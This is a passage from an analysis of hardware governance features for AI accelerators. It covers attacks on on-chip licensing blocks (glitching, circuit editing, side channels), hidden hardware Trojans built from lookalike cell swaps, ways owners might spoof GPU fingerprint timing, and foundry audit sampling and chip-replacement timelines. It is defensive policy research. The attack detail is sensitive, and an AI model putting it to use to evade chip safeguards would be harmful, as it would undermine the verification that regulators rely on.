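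| Broken signature algorithm | Almost none | Several algorithms, and some blocks that use no cryptography |
| Stolen signing key | Almost none | Several signers, secure storage, different keys for different batches |
| Glitching | New attempts on each chip | Random timing, glitch detectors, physically separate blocks |
| Circuit editing | Thousands of precise edits | Security transistors next to essential ones, duplicate counters, blocks in places that are hard to reach |
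| Extracting secrets from the chip | Depends on whether chips share secrets | No secrets in the main design, and a different secret in each block of other designs |

Using several block designs is the most useful protection against attacks that spread easily. However, it gives the designer more circuits to check, and a mistake in any of them could halt lawful use.

### Three levels of attacker

How much resistance is enough depends on who is attacking. Ansari divides attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and states.

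Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to alter poorly protected firmware, disguise their workloads or look for mistakes in how a chip checks licences. Signed firmware and secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware, can in principle deal with these attacks, and high-end accelerators already have some form of both. According to the RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

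Well-resourced groups could buy equipment for glitching and for side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. States with semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories could edit circuits, probe wires and reverse-engineer whole chips. Ansari thinks it is economically implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one, and he sees sabotage during design or manufacture as the more serious danger. Petrie's $1 billion project falls between these two levels because it isn't a state but could probably afford a very good laboratory.

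Ansari concludes that circumvention should cost commercial actors and non-state groups more than compliance, and that a state's tampering should leave evidence. That is a sensible standard, but the price of compliance varies widely between buyers. A company that can buy a licensed H100 for $30,000 has no reason to spend $100,000 unlocking a smuggled one, but a buyer under an export ban might, because it can't get a licensed chip at any price.

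Ansari's main objection to Petrie's design concerns the groups in the middle. He thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room for defences against side channels and glitching, which take up area, power and design effort in smartcards and payment terminals. Petrie's own numbers support this, since the signature-checking circuit leaves only about 4,000 transistors for the random-number generator, the usage counter, the essential operation and all of the defences.

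But the budget could grow. If defences tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would use 1.5 per cent of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5 per cent. Side-channel protection also matters less for the main design than Ansari suggests, because a block that only checks signatures holds no secret that could leak.

Side channels do matter for the variants that store secret keys, and Petrie's paper seems to understate the area needed to protect against them. It lists an AES cipher circuit with side-channel protection at 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process. That area would hold only about 30 logic gates, and even very small AES circuits need a few thousand. If the intended figure was 20,000 square micrometres, the circuit would have nearly 30,000 gates, about three times as many as the signature checker. It would not fit into a 40,000-transistor block, but 10,000 copies would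 still use only about 1.5 per cent of an H100's transistors.

Ansari's objection is strongest on glitching, which threatens every version of the block. Petrie had proposed countermeasures seven months earlier. Each block would run its critical checks at random moments, so that one disturbance couldn't disrupt them all, and a glitch detector would reset the block's allowance. He also argues that glitches are unreliable even against a single security check, so they are unlikely to succeed against thousands of separate circuits. Random timing should require little extra circuitry because each block already generates random numbers. The detectors need more space, and nobody appears to have published a layout that includes them.

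### What happened when people attacked real chips

A public contest offers some evidence on glitch detectors. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi invited people to break the security of its RP2350, a low-cost microcontroller. The contest closed at the end of December, and four winners each received $20,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced*. *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, a talk about the contest, reports that participants found five different attacks on the chip's secure boot process, even though the chip had glitch detectors and a separate processor for redundant checks.

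The RP2350 is far simpler than an AI accelerator, and an attacker had to defeat one boot process instead of thousands of blocks. The result still counts against relying on detectors alone. A detector senses conditions at one place on the chip and may miss a disturbance elsewhere. Thousands of detectors would leave fewer gaps but take up more chip area, which is Ansari's concern. One of the five attacks read data from antifuses, the type of memory that some of Petrie's variants use to store their secrets.

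The contest also shows the value of letting outsiders attack a design early. For $80,000 in prizes, Raspberry Pi learned of weaknesses in its chip and put fixes into a new revision. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) also proposed mitigations. Chips already sold keep their old circuits, so a governance feature would need a contest like this before it was built into millions of accelerators.

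### What chip companies promise

Companies that sell on-die security generally don't claim to stop the attacks that matter most for a governance feature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a root of trust on the GPU's die that checks the chip's identity and firmware using a key fused into the chip. The protection covers software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on the GPU's connections, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page, the newer Rubin GPUs have the same family of features.

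NVIDIA's scheme also depends on the server's main processor, and Chuang and colleagues got past the scheme through that processor. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both responded that attacks requiring physical access were outside their threat models. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), leaves that position unchanged. Trusted Firmware's *Generic Threat Model*, for security firmware on Arm processors, excludes attackers who open a chip or rewire it with a focused ion beam. It also excludes power analysis, which doesn't require any change to the chip.

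These companies designed their products mainly for cloud customers who trust the data centre's guards but not necessarily its software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected against interposers. That doesn't help a regulator if the suspected attacker is the company or state that runs the data centre. *TEE Anchor* traces the weakness to the way the processor encrypts memory and says fixing it requires hardware changes. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't fix current processors with an update.

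A company's decision to exclude an attack makes existing security features poor evidence for how a governance feature would hold up against the chip's owner, though it doesn't mean that the attack is easy. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of a workshop with hardware-security researchers, list robust protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

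Outsiders also struggle to check the protections that companies do promise. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security study of NVIDIA's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how the system works before they could test whether it protected data moving between the processor and the GPU.

Open designs could make inspection easier. Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposal recommends basing a guarantee processor on OpenTitan or a similar project called Caliptra. OpenTitan's threat model includes side-channel attacks and deliberately induced faults, which many commercial products exclude from theirs. Caliptra's specification, published by the CHIPS Alliance, does not cover integrating the circuit into a particular chip. This is a serious gap for governance because resistance to glitching and circuit editing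 depends heavily on where the designer puts each transistor and wire.

### What the highest certification covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, devices that store keys and encrypt data. At level 4, the highest, a module must have a protective envelope that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the secret keys. It also needs protection against induced faults and abnormal voltages and temperatures.

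Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. They judge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the standard was not explicitly meant to cover attacks by states and calls for a stricter specification for hardware that protects the most valuable AI models.

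A level 4 certificate would also not cover everything a regulator needs. A certified device succeeds if it erases its keys before an attacker can read them, but Petrie's main security block has no secret to erase, and the regulator needs the chip to stop computing. Certification could still be very useful for the modules that hold the authoriser's signing key, since the standard was written for that kind of use.

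Putting a whole accelerator inside such an envelope would be harder because accelerators give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, or using a sealed liquid loop that transfers heat at the enclosure's wall. A large enclosure around a server tray or rack would be quicker to develop, but opening it would give an attacker access to many accelerators at once. Repairs would also be difficult, since the enclosure should ideally stay closed once in service.

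### Recognising a chip without a stored key

Location checks depend on knowing which chip has answered. If an owner extracted a chip's attestation key, a decoy at the declared site could use it to answer while the real chip ran elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) addresses this risk by identifying a GPU from small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key.

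One method fingerprints a GPU by having many of its parts race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint. The verifier records each chip's fingerprints before sale. For each later check, it sends a new seed, a number that changes which threads take part in the race and how long they wait, so the owner can't just send back an old answer.

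Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two. They identified the right GPU from a single run 98.8 per cent of the time. When they ran the test twice and kept the closer match, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100.

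These results are promising, but they come from only 24 chips. An owner with 100,000 GPUs could search for two with similar fingerprints, and 24 chips are too few to tell us much about how often such pairs occur. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to establish whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, change temperature, move to another site or restart.

Timing is probably a bigger problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds. The chip could then be more than 4,000 kilometres farther away without its reply arriving late. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might speed up the calculation, or simulate the chip well enough not to need it. They propose developing many different fingerprinting functions and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones couldn't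 be sure of passing the next check.

The security blocks' random nonces don't identify the chip that produced them, so fingerprinting could complement the blocks. It can't replace them, because recognising a chip doesn't stop it from computing.

### When evidence of tampering is enough

A tamper-evident device keeps visible traces of interference. A tamper-responsive device detects interference and disables the chip before the attacker can get past its safeguards. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify how owners have used their chips, but that guaranteeing how the chips will be used requires tamper response.

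If a treaty requires states to report their large training runs, a state that cheats but wants to remain a trusted member has to avoid discovery, so a good chance of being caught may deter it. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's work verifying that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Inspectors could examine a random sample rather than every chip. If a state had tampered with 10,000 of its million accelerators, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one tampered chip. If inspectors recognised tampering only half of the time, they would need a sample of about 600 for the same chance of detecting it. The state would have to let them choose from all of its chips, and they would have to return often enough to catch a forbidden training run before it finished.

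Finding edits on a compute die would probably require opening the package and destroying the chip. Destroying 300 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, which is affordable for a treaty on this scale. Seals on an enclosure would be cheaper to check, and data centres usually have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to do this across much of a data centre without anyone noticing.

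Evidence of tampering doesn't restrain a state that is willing to break the agreement openly. Suppose a state has promised not to train models above a certain size on its chips for five years. If its engineers can remove the safeguards in a week, the promise lasts only as long as the government wants to keep it. A tamper response would disable the chips when the state tried to remove the safeguards.

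Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip permanently. Capacitors on the board could send a damaging voltage through it, which might work as a retrofit. Antifuses across the die could change state and stop the circuit from working. They consider antifuses highly effective, but the designer would have to include them before manufacture.

A compute die can't provide a complete tamper response by itself, because its circuits do nothing while the power is off. An attacker could unplug the chip and work on it without setting off an alarm. Petrie and Aarne would put sensors in an enclosure around the chip, such as a conductive mesh that registers a break, and power them with a battery. If false alarms destroyed one chip in 1,000 each year, an owner of 100,000 H100s would lose $3 million worth of hardware.

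An enclosure can also work without a battery if the chip derives a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure's wall. Breaking the wall destroys the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs to run. But every chip may need the same firmware, so if one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy, an attacker might be able to use it on all of them.

Security blocks can support a promise about future use without destroying anything, because the authoriser can stop issuing licences. They mainly delay a state that works openly to disable them on its own chips. At ten minutes per block, 100 machines would need 19 years to disable the blocks on 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each. If the state's engineers reduced that to ten seconds per block, the work would take about four months.

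## How could an outsider check what the foundry printed?

A state that controls a design team or a foundry can change the circuit before production instead of disabling security blocks one chip at a time. Every die printed from the altered masks then carries the change. Having thousands of blocks doesn't protect against this, just as it doesn't protect against an accidental design mistake.

A treaty partner's fears depend on who made the chips. If a rival made them for its own data centres, the governance circuit might be missing or have a secret bypass. If the partner bought them from a rival, they might contain hidden circuits for spying or sabotage, as China suspected of Nvidia's H20. Petrie and Aarne give examples of both. A state that helps to design a protective enclosure could leave it open to one particular laser attack. A state that wanted to hold back a rival could add a circuit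 that stops the chips on a signal or at a set time, or one that causes occasional errors, slowing AI development for no obvious reason. They compare such sabotage with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and think it may be very hard to rule out weaknesses planted by a state.

Without a microscope, inspectors could switch on a chip without a licence and confirm that it does no useful work, then try a valid licence, an old one and an altered one. These tests would show that the licensing circuit is present and works under ordinary conditions, but not that it has no backdoor. As Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), an attacker can give a hidden circuit a trigger so rare that realistic tests never set it off. To find such a circuit, inspectors have to examine the design and the silicon.

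### Reading the design and checking the masks

O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the governance mechanism and nothing else about the chip. Outsiders could then look for mistakes and see what data the mechanism can send. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the published code matches the layout that went to the foundry. Chip companies already have software that can prove that a netlist has the same logic as the original code and that a layout has the same connections as the netlist.

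Comparing the layout with the masks is harder. The features on a modern chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so the foundry distorts the mask shapes to make the printed features match the layout. An inspector would need software that predicts what each mask will print, but foundries keep the details of their printing processes secret. Even a perfect match would apply only to the masks the inspector saw, and the foundry could use a second version of a few masks for some of the wafers. Petrie therefore recommends both auditing the final design and taking apart a statistical sample of the manufactured chips.

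### Comparing real chips with their design files

The best public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). The team had four chips from different manufacturing generations and the design file for each. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*). The rest of the team then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what he had changed or where.

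The researchers milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which holds the standard cells. These are small ready-made circuits, such as single logic gates, that designers take from a library. The researchers took thousands of pictures of this layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then joined the pictures, lined them up with the design file and compared each cell with others of the same type.

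Each chip differed from the altered file in ten places. In four of them, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six it had a different logic cell from the one in the file.

| Generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
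| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust caused some of the difficulty. According to Ruhr University Bochum, one speck can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope made for imaging chips to improve the results.

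The method checks the cells but not the metal wiring above them. This matters for a governance feature because someone could disconnect a security block by moving a wire and leave every cell in place. Better pictures of the cell layer wouldn't reveal the change, so inspectors would have to remove and photograph the metal layers one at a time.

### Different cells that look the same

Dorschel and Walendy's team re-examined the same images to find out whether the misses at 28 nanometres came from poor image quality or from the cells themselves. Their method compares the positions of the vias, small vertical contacts that show up as bright dots. They combined 50 examples of each cell type to reduce the effect of dust and noise in any one image.

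The new method found all six replaced cells on every chip, including the three that the earlier method had missed. It also cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres, but raised them from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres because it misclassified bright flaws in the images as contacts.

But the changes in the original test were random, and a skilled attacker would choose them more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library that do different things but have identical contact patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. Most pairs are opposites, such as an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

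To show what an attacker could do, the researchers swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre layout of a small open-source processor. The change gave every program the highest level of access. They didn't manufacture the altered design, but its cells would look normal in pictures like those in the original study.

A similar swap could reverse a security block's decision about whether a licence is valid. Inspectors would notice if the block then ran without a licence, so an attacker would want to combine the swap with a rare trigger, which takes more changes. The matching pair at 40 nanometres is more worrying for Petrie's design. One cell fixes a wire at 1 and the other at 0, and a designer could use such cells to store the authoriser's public key. Inspectors then couldn't tell from the pictures which key was on the die. They would find out if the foundry had replaced the only key, because genuine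 licences would fail, but they probably wouldn't if it had replaced a spare key that nobody had used yet.

The designer can leave the lookalike cells out of the circuit, so that any swap would change the picture. For the 28-nanometre processor, excluding nine types of cell added only 0.013 per cent to the area and 0.022 per cent to the power use. A regulator could reasonably make this a condition for approving a governance circuit. Excluding the cells doesn't help against changes to doping, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves. Some microscope methods can show doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole die.

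### How many dies to take apart

Electron-microscope inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can't examine the chips that people will use. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends a "cut-and-choose" procedure, in which inspectors pick some chips at random to destroy and the owner keeps the rest.

Suppose a fraction q of the dies is altered and inspectors take n dies at random from a large stock. The chance that all n are unaltered is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of getting at least one altered die is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is about 95 per cent, as in the earlier example of tampered accelerators. To have a 95 per cent chance at other values of q, inspectors need roughly 3/q dies, which is 30 if one die in ten is altered and 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

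If the foundry altered the masks for the whole run, every die has the change and inspecting one is enough. If it used altered masks for only some wafers, the inspector needs a sample. Sampling is a good check on large-scale cheating but a very poor one on targeted spying. A state that wants thousands of unlocked chips has to alter so many dies that a modest sample can catch it, but a spy might need only ten altered chips in the right data centre. If those ten were among a million, a sample of 300 would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including one.

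The calculation also assumes that imaging always detects an altered die. A larger sample makes up for random misses, but if the attacker used lookalike cells, imaging would miss every altered die, and checking 3,000 dies would be no more useful than checking one.

Inspectors also have to draw the sample from the dies that will go into use, because a foundry that knew in advance which wafers they would examine could print those honestly. Choosing dies from finished wafers would be cheaper than destroying complete accelerators, but inspectors would then have to follow the remaining dies through packaging to make sure nobody replaced them.

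### Imaging a chip as large as an H100

Both studies stop at 28 nanometres, and the H100 is several generations more advanced. Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will become more common as features shrink, because the cells have to follow a more regular pattern. Their evidence is weak, since they had only one library at each size and the 40-nanometre library had the fewest lookalike cells.

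Die size is also a problem. The 28-nanometre images covered 0.962 square millimetres and took 36 hours. An H100's die is about 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need about three and a half years. Twenty microscopes could do it in about two months, which is feasible for one die but not for 300. The real time would probably be longer because smaller features need finer images, and halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels.

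Inspectors could save most of that time by imaging only the governance circuit. If 10,000 security blocks take up 0.5 per cent of the die, they cover about 4 square millimetres, which one microscope could image in six days at the 28-nanometre speed. Ten microscopes could image the blocks on 300 dies in about six months. Inspectors might sensibly image one die completely, in case the masks for the whole run are bad, and only the blocks on the others.

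X-rays can show the wiring as well as the transistors without removing layers. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports three-dimensional images of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, which is fine enough for the chips used in AI. The researchers cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip, so this demonstration was destructive too. The same institute has imaged a 16-nanometre chip without cutting out a piece, but at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

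Collecting the data for the 4-nanometre image took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) says that an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce this to an hour. About 40 million samples of that size would fit on an H100's die, so imaging them all at an hour each would take more than 4,000 years. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection, but hope to speed them up by using the regular structure of chips. For now, X-rays look more useful for examining a few suspicious places that an electron microscope has already found.

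### An open block in a closed chip

All of this imaging compares a chip with its design file. Puschner and colleagues assume the original layout is free of backdoors, and so does the later study. If the designer put a flaw in the layout, the chip will match the file and the comparison won't reveal it. Someone has to read the design to find it, which weakens the case for putting the feature deep in the die.

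Petrie and Aarne note that spreading the governance circuit throughout the accelerator makes it harder to disable, but also makes outside audits difficult because the circuit is mixed in with the company's trade secrets. They propose keeping the guarantee processor in a dedicated block with a published design, which outsiders could compare with scans of randomly chosen chips.

How much this proves depends on what the auditor is worried about. An open block is a fairly good answer for a buyer who fears that the treaty has introduced a backdoor, because the buyer can see what the block does and which signals connect it to the rest of the chip. A hidden circuit could still exist elsewhere on the die, but the buyer of any foreign accelerator runs that risk, with or without a governance feature.

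For a state that fears cheating, the open block is much less convincing. Even if the block is perfect, the rest of the chip could contain a route around it. Petrie would counter such routes by auditing the whole chip's layout, but that requires the access that an open block is meant to make unnecessary. The rest of the die also supplies the block's power and clock signal, so a hidden circuit could disturb them on command and cause a glitch from inside the chip.

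Petrie and Aarne's interlock reduces how much auditors need to see, because they can ignore the accelerator's internal workings. They still need to know that data and instructions can enter or leave only through the interlock, which means examining the edges of the die and every external connection. This is less work than auditing the whole layout, but the designer would have to show them more than the interlock itself.

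A possible compromise is to audit the layout with software in a sealed room. The inspectors would bring a program that traces the routes through a layout, the designer would bring the layout, and only the result would leave the room. Both sides would keep a digital fingerprint of the layout file so they could later confirm that the foundry and the imaging laboratory had used the same file. Someone would still have to write a program that recognises every route that matters in an unfamiliar chip, and both sides would have to trust the computer that ran it.

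Petrie and Aarne also suggest ways to depend less on any one manufacturer. A chip could carry three guarantee processors from different companies and act only when two agree. But a single foundry prints everything on a compute die, so the processors would have to be on separate dies, where they are easier to tamper with. Another option is reconfigurable logic, whose function the user sets after manufacture. The foundry wouldn't know which part of it would later check licences, so it would have trouble placing a useful flaw. Reconfigurable logic could fit on the compute die, though the designer would have to protect the configuration from the chip's owner.

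Governments that worry about foreign chips usually rely on suppliers they trust instead of inspecting what they buy. *Trusted Chips*, a white paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the US Department of Defense's Trusted Foundry Program, which began in 2003 and is now part of a wider scheme for trusted suppliers. By early 2024 the scheme had accredited 82 suppliers, 16 of them for foundry services. It is meant for defence systems, where cost matters less than in commercial products. Making its own accelerators this way would help protect a state from foreign sabotage, but its treaty partners would have more reason to fear cheating, because the state they want to check would control the foundry.

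## Why can the feature not be added to existing chips, and how long would replacement take?

Nobody can add the governance circuit to a die that was made without it. A foundry forms the transistors in the silicon and then builds the wiring on top, after which the circuit is fixed. A focused ion beam can cut or join a few wires on a finished chip, but it can't create the 400 million transistors that 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks would need. A government that wants the feature on the die has to wait for new dies, and how long that takes depends on how far along each design is.

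### Finished chips, current designs and future designs

Finished chips include accelerators in data centres, spares in warehouses and unpackaged dies. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research institute Epoch AI. Regulators can apply some controls to these chips without changing the die. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says that location checks could start with little delay, using functions the chips already have. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that verification hardware installed in data centres could support some agreements within a few years.

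A designer can change the circuit of a chip already in production by revising some of the masks. The cheaper kind of revision changes only the masks for the wiring. Designers usually scatter spare logic gates across a die so that they can repair a mistake by connecting a spare gate in place of a faulty one. The foundry can even apply a wiring revision to unfinished wafers that have their transistors but not yet their wiring.

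A wiring revision can't add transistors, however, and spare gates are meant for small repairs. Suppose a die had enough spare gates for 100 security blocks, or about 4 million transistors. An attacker who could safely disable a block 999 times out of 1,000 would still safely disable all 100 about nine times in ten. The revision would be more useful for smaller changes, such as disconnecting a debugging port or connecting one of the chip's existing usage counters to a circuit that can stop the chip. Either change could make a firmware licence harder to evade.

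The larger kind of revision replaces the masks for the transistor layers too. It can add any circuit that fits, but the designer has to make room on a crowded die, reroute the wiring and check the timing again. Adding thousands of blocks that control essential operations comes close to redesigning the chip. The designer then has to test the new dies, and customers may want to test them in their servers before placing large orders.

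Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Even if a revision cost $100 million, that would only equal the price of about 3,300 H100s at $30,000 each. But going by the usual turnaround that Trippel and colleagues give, the foundry needs about three months to make the first dies, and another three if those dies are faulty. Design work beforehand and packaging and testing afterward add more time.

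Most designers would therefore probably wait for their next design. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering timelines, but some sources estimate that a major change of architecture takes three years from design to rollout. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024, and began shipping Rubin in 2026. If it keeps to that pace, its engineers are already well into designing the 2028 generation, and the generation due in 2030 would be the first with a full design cycle to meet a requirement adopted in December 2026. Nvidia might manage to fit the feature into the 2028 chip, but it would have less time to find mistakes that it couldn't fix after manufacture.

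### The published estimates

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development, the training of the largest models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts serious work on the change. If that work started in December 2026, the replacement would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

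CNAS expected development to take 18 months to four years. Ansari reports that the same study adds four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of 5.5 to eight years. Counting from December 2026, that would end between mid-2032 and late 2034.

Onni Aarne helped write both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Neither includes the time needed to negotiate a treaty or pass a law. According to CSIS, the government could mandate further mechanisms, such as anti-tamper features or throttling, within two years under the proposed US Chip Security Act. If designers waited for that mandate and then needed three years, the first chips would arrive about five years after the bill became law.

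Petrie and Aarne chose their 2027 target because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 might still depend on the hardware in them. A designer who started now would have a new design ready by the end of 2027 only if the work went as fast as Petrie and Aarne's most optimistic estimate.

The figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years matches a study of chips' "frontier lifespan" by Epoch AI. The study defines this as the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, where a frontier model is one that was among the ten largest by training computation at publication. The median was 2.7 years for the 12 designs that had dropped out of frontier training, and 3.9 years for the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, which ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

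This measure counts from the old chip's release, while Petrie and Aarne count from the new chip's release. If the last design without the feature came out two years before the first design with it, the old chip would have only 0.7 to 1.9 years of frontier use left when the new one came out. The total would then be 1.7 to 5.9 years.

But the lifespans come from a market where the newest chip was usually the best choice. If new chips needed a licence and old ones didn't, anyone planning a forbidden training run would have a reason to stay with the old ones. For a treaty, this probably matters more than the error in the starting date, because the owners it most needs to restrain would keep the old chips longest.

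Both estimates also predate the AI tools of 2026, which may help engineers write and check a circuit faster. The time in the foundry would stay the same, and treaty partners would still need to inspect the design. But cutting a three-year cycle to 18 months would make a large difference, because the installed stock of chips grows quickly in the meantime.

### How fast new chips would outnumber old ones

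If the computing power of all installed chips doubles every T months, the share that comes from chips made since the feature first shipped is easy to calculate. Call the month of the first shipment d and a later month t. Between them the stock doubles (t − d)/T times, so the chips that existed at month d make up 2^(−(t − d)/T) of the stock at month t. The rest is new:

f = 1 − 2^(−(t − d)/T)

Suppose the first dies ship after 36 months and a regulator measures total computing power after 60. Chips made since the first shipment would provide 81 per cent of the total if it doubles every ten months, and 50 per cent if it doubles every 24 months.

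The total computing power of installed AI chips is probably doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. When sales grow steadily at this rate for several years, the installed total grows at nearly the same rate, because chips sold in recent quarters make up most of it.

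Estimates of the stock itself suggest similar or faster growth. Epoch AI found that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to the end of 2024, doubling every ten months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth in the total for all major designers at about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the total tripled in 2025. A November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives growth of 2.6-fold in a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months.

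The table shows the share of computing power in chips made since the first shipment, at three rates of growth.

| Time since the first dies shipped | Stock doubles every 9 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60% | 50% | 29% |
| 2 years | 84% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | 65% |
| 5 years | 99% | 97% | 82% |

The formula assumes that every chip made after month d has the feature. Nvidia's move from its Ampere generation (including the A100) to its Hopper generation (including the H100) suggests that this can be nearly true. In Epoch AI's data, Hopper's share of Nvidia's installed computing power rose from 3 per cent in early 2023 to 77 per cent in late 2024. With a ten-month doubling time, the formula also gives 77 per cent for those 21 months.

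Buyers wanted Hopper chips because they were faster, but some might prefer an older chip to one that needs a licence. If total computing power doubled every nine months and only half of what was added in the first year had the feature, coverage after two years would be 72 per cent instead of 84. A participating foundry would therefore need a firm date to stop making chips to the old designs.

Growth could also slow. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Electricity supply is likely to limit growth. If the stock kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about 40-fold from late 2025 to late 2029. Even if chips continued to become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, the stock would need about ten times as much electricity. AI data centres already had a capacity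 of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

A treaty that limited chip production would slow the replacement of old chips, and one that stopped production would prevent it. Freezing production at its current level would slow replacement much less, because the existing stock is small relative to current production. With a nine-month doubling time, all the computing power ever sold equals only about 13 months of production at the latest rate. If production stayed at the rate it had reached at month d, chips with the feature would have 65 per cent of the computing power after two years and 79 per cent after four.

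### How long old chips stay in use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals because growth makes the effect small. Even if no chips were ever retired, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock. Many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

The physical lifetime of an accelerator is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes an average of five years in its estimates for Nvidia, with a range from three to more than nine. The range comes from two sets of failure records. In a cluster of 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs, each GPU failed once every 2.9 years on average. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or about one per GPU every nine years. Not all of those failures destroyed the chip, so actual lifetimes are probably longer.

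Owners also have economic reasons to keep old chips. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry accused technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, which he estimated would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Analysts at Alpine Macro replied that better software can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was when new, and that demand for running trained models keeps older chips useful. CNAS (2026) found that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago.

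That evidence supports Alpine Macro's view of how long chips stay useful, which is a problem for a regulator waiting for owners to scrap them. A shortage may end and rents may then fall, but an owner who wants to avoid a licence would still have a reason to keep an unprofitable old chip.

### A smaller share of a larger total

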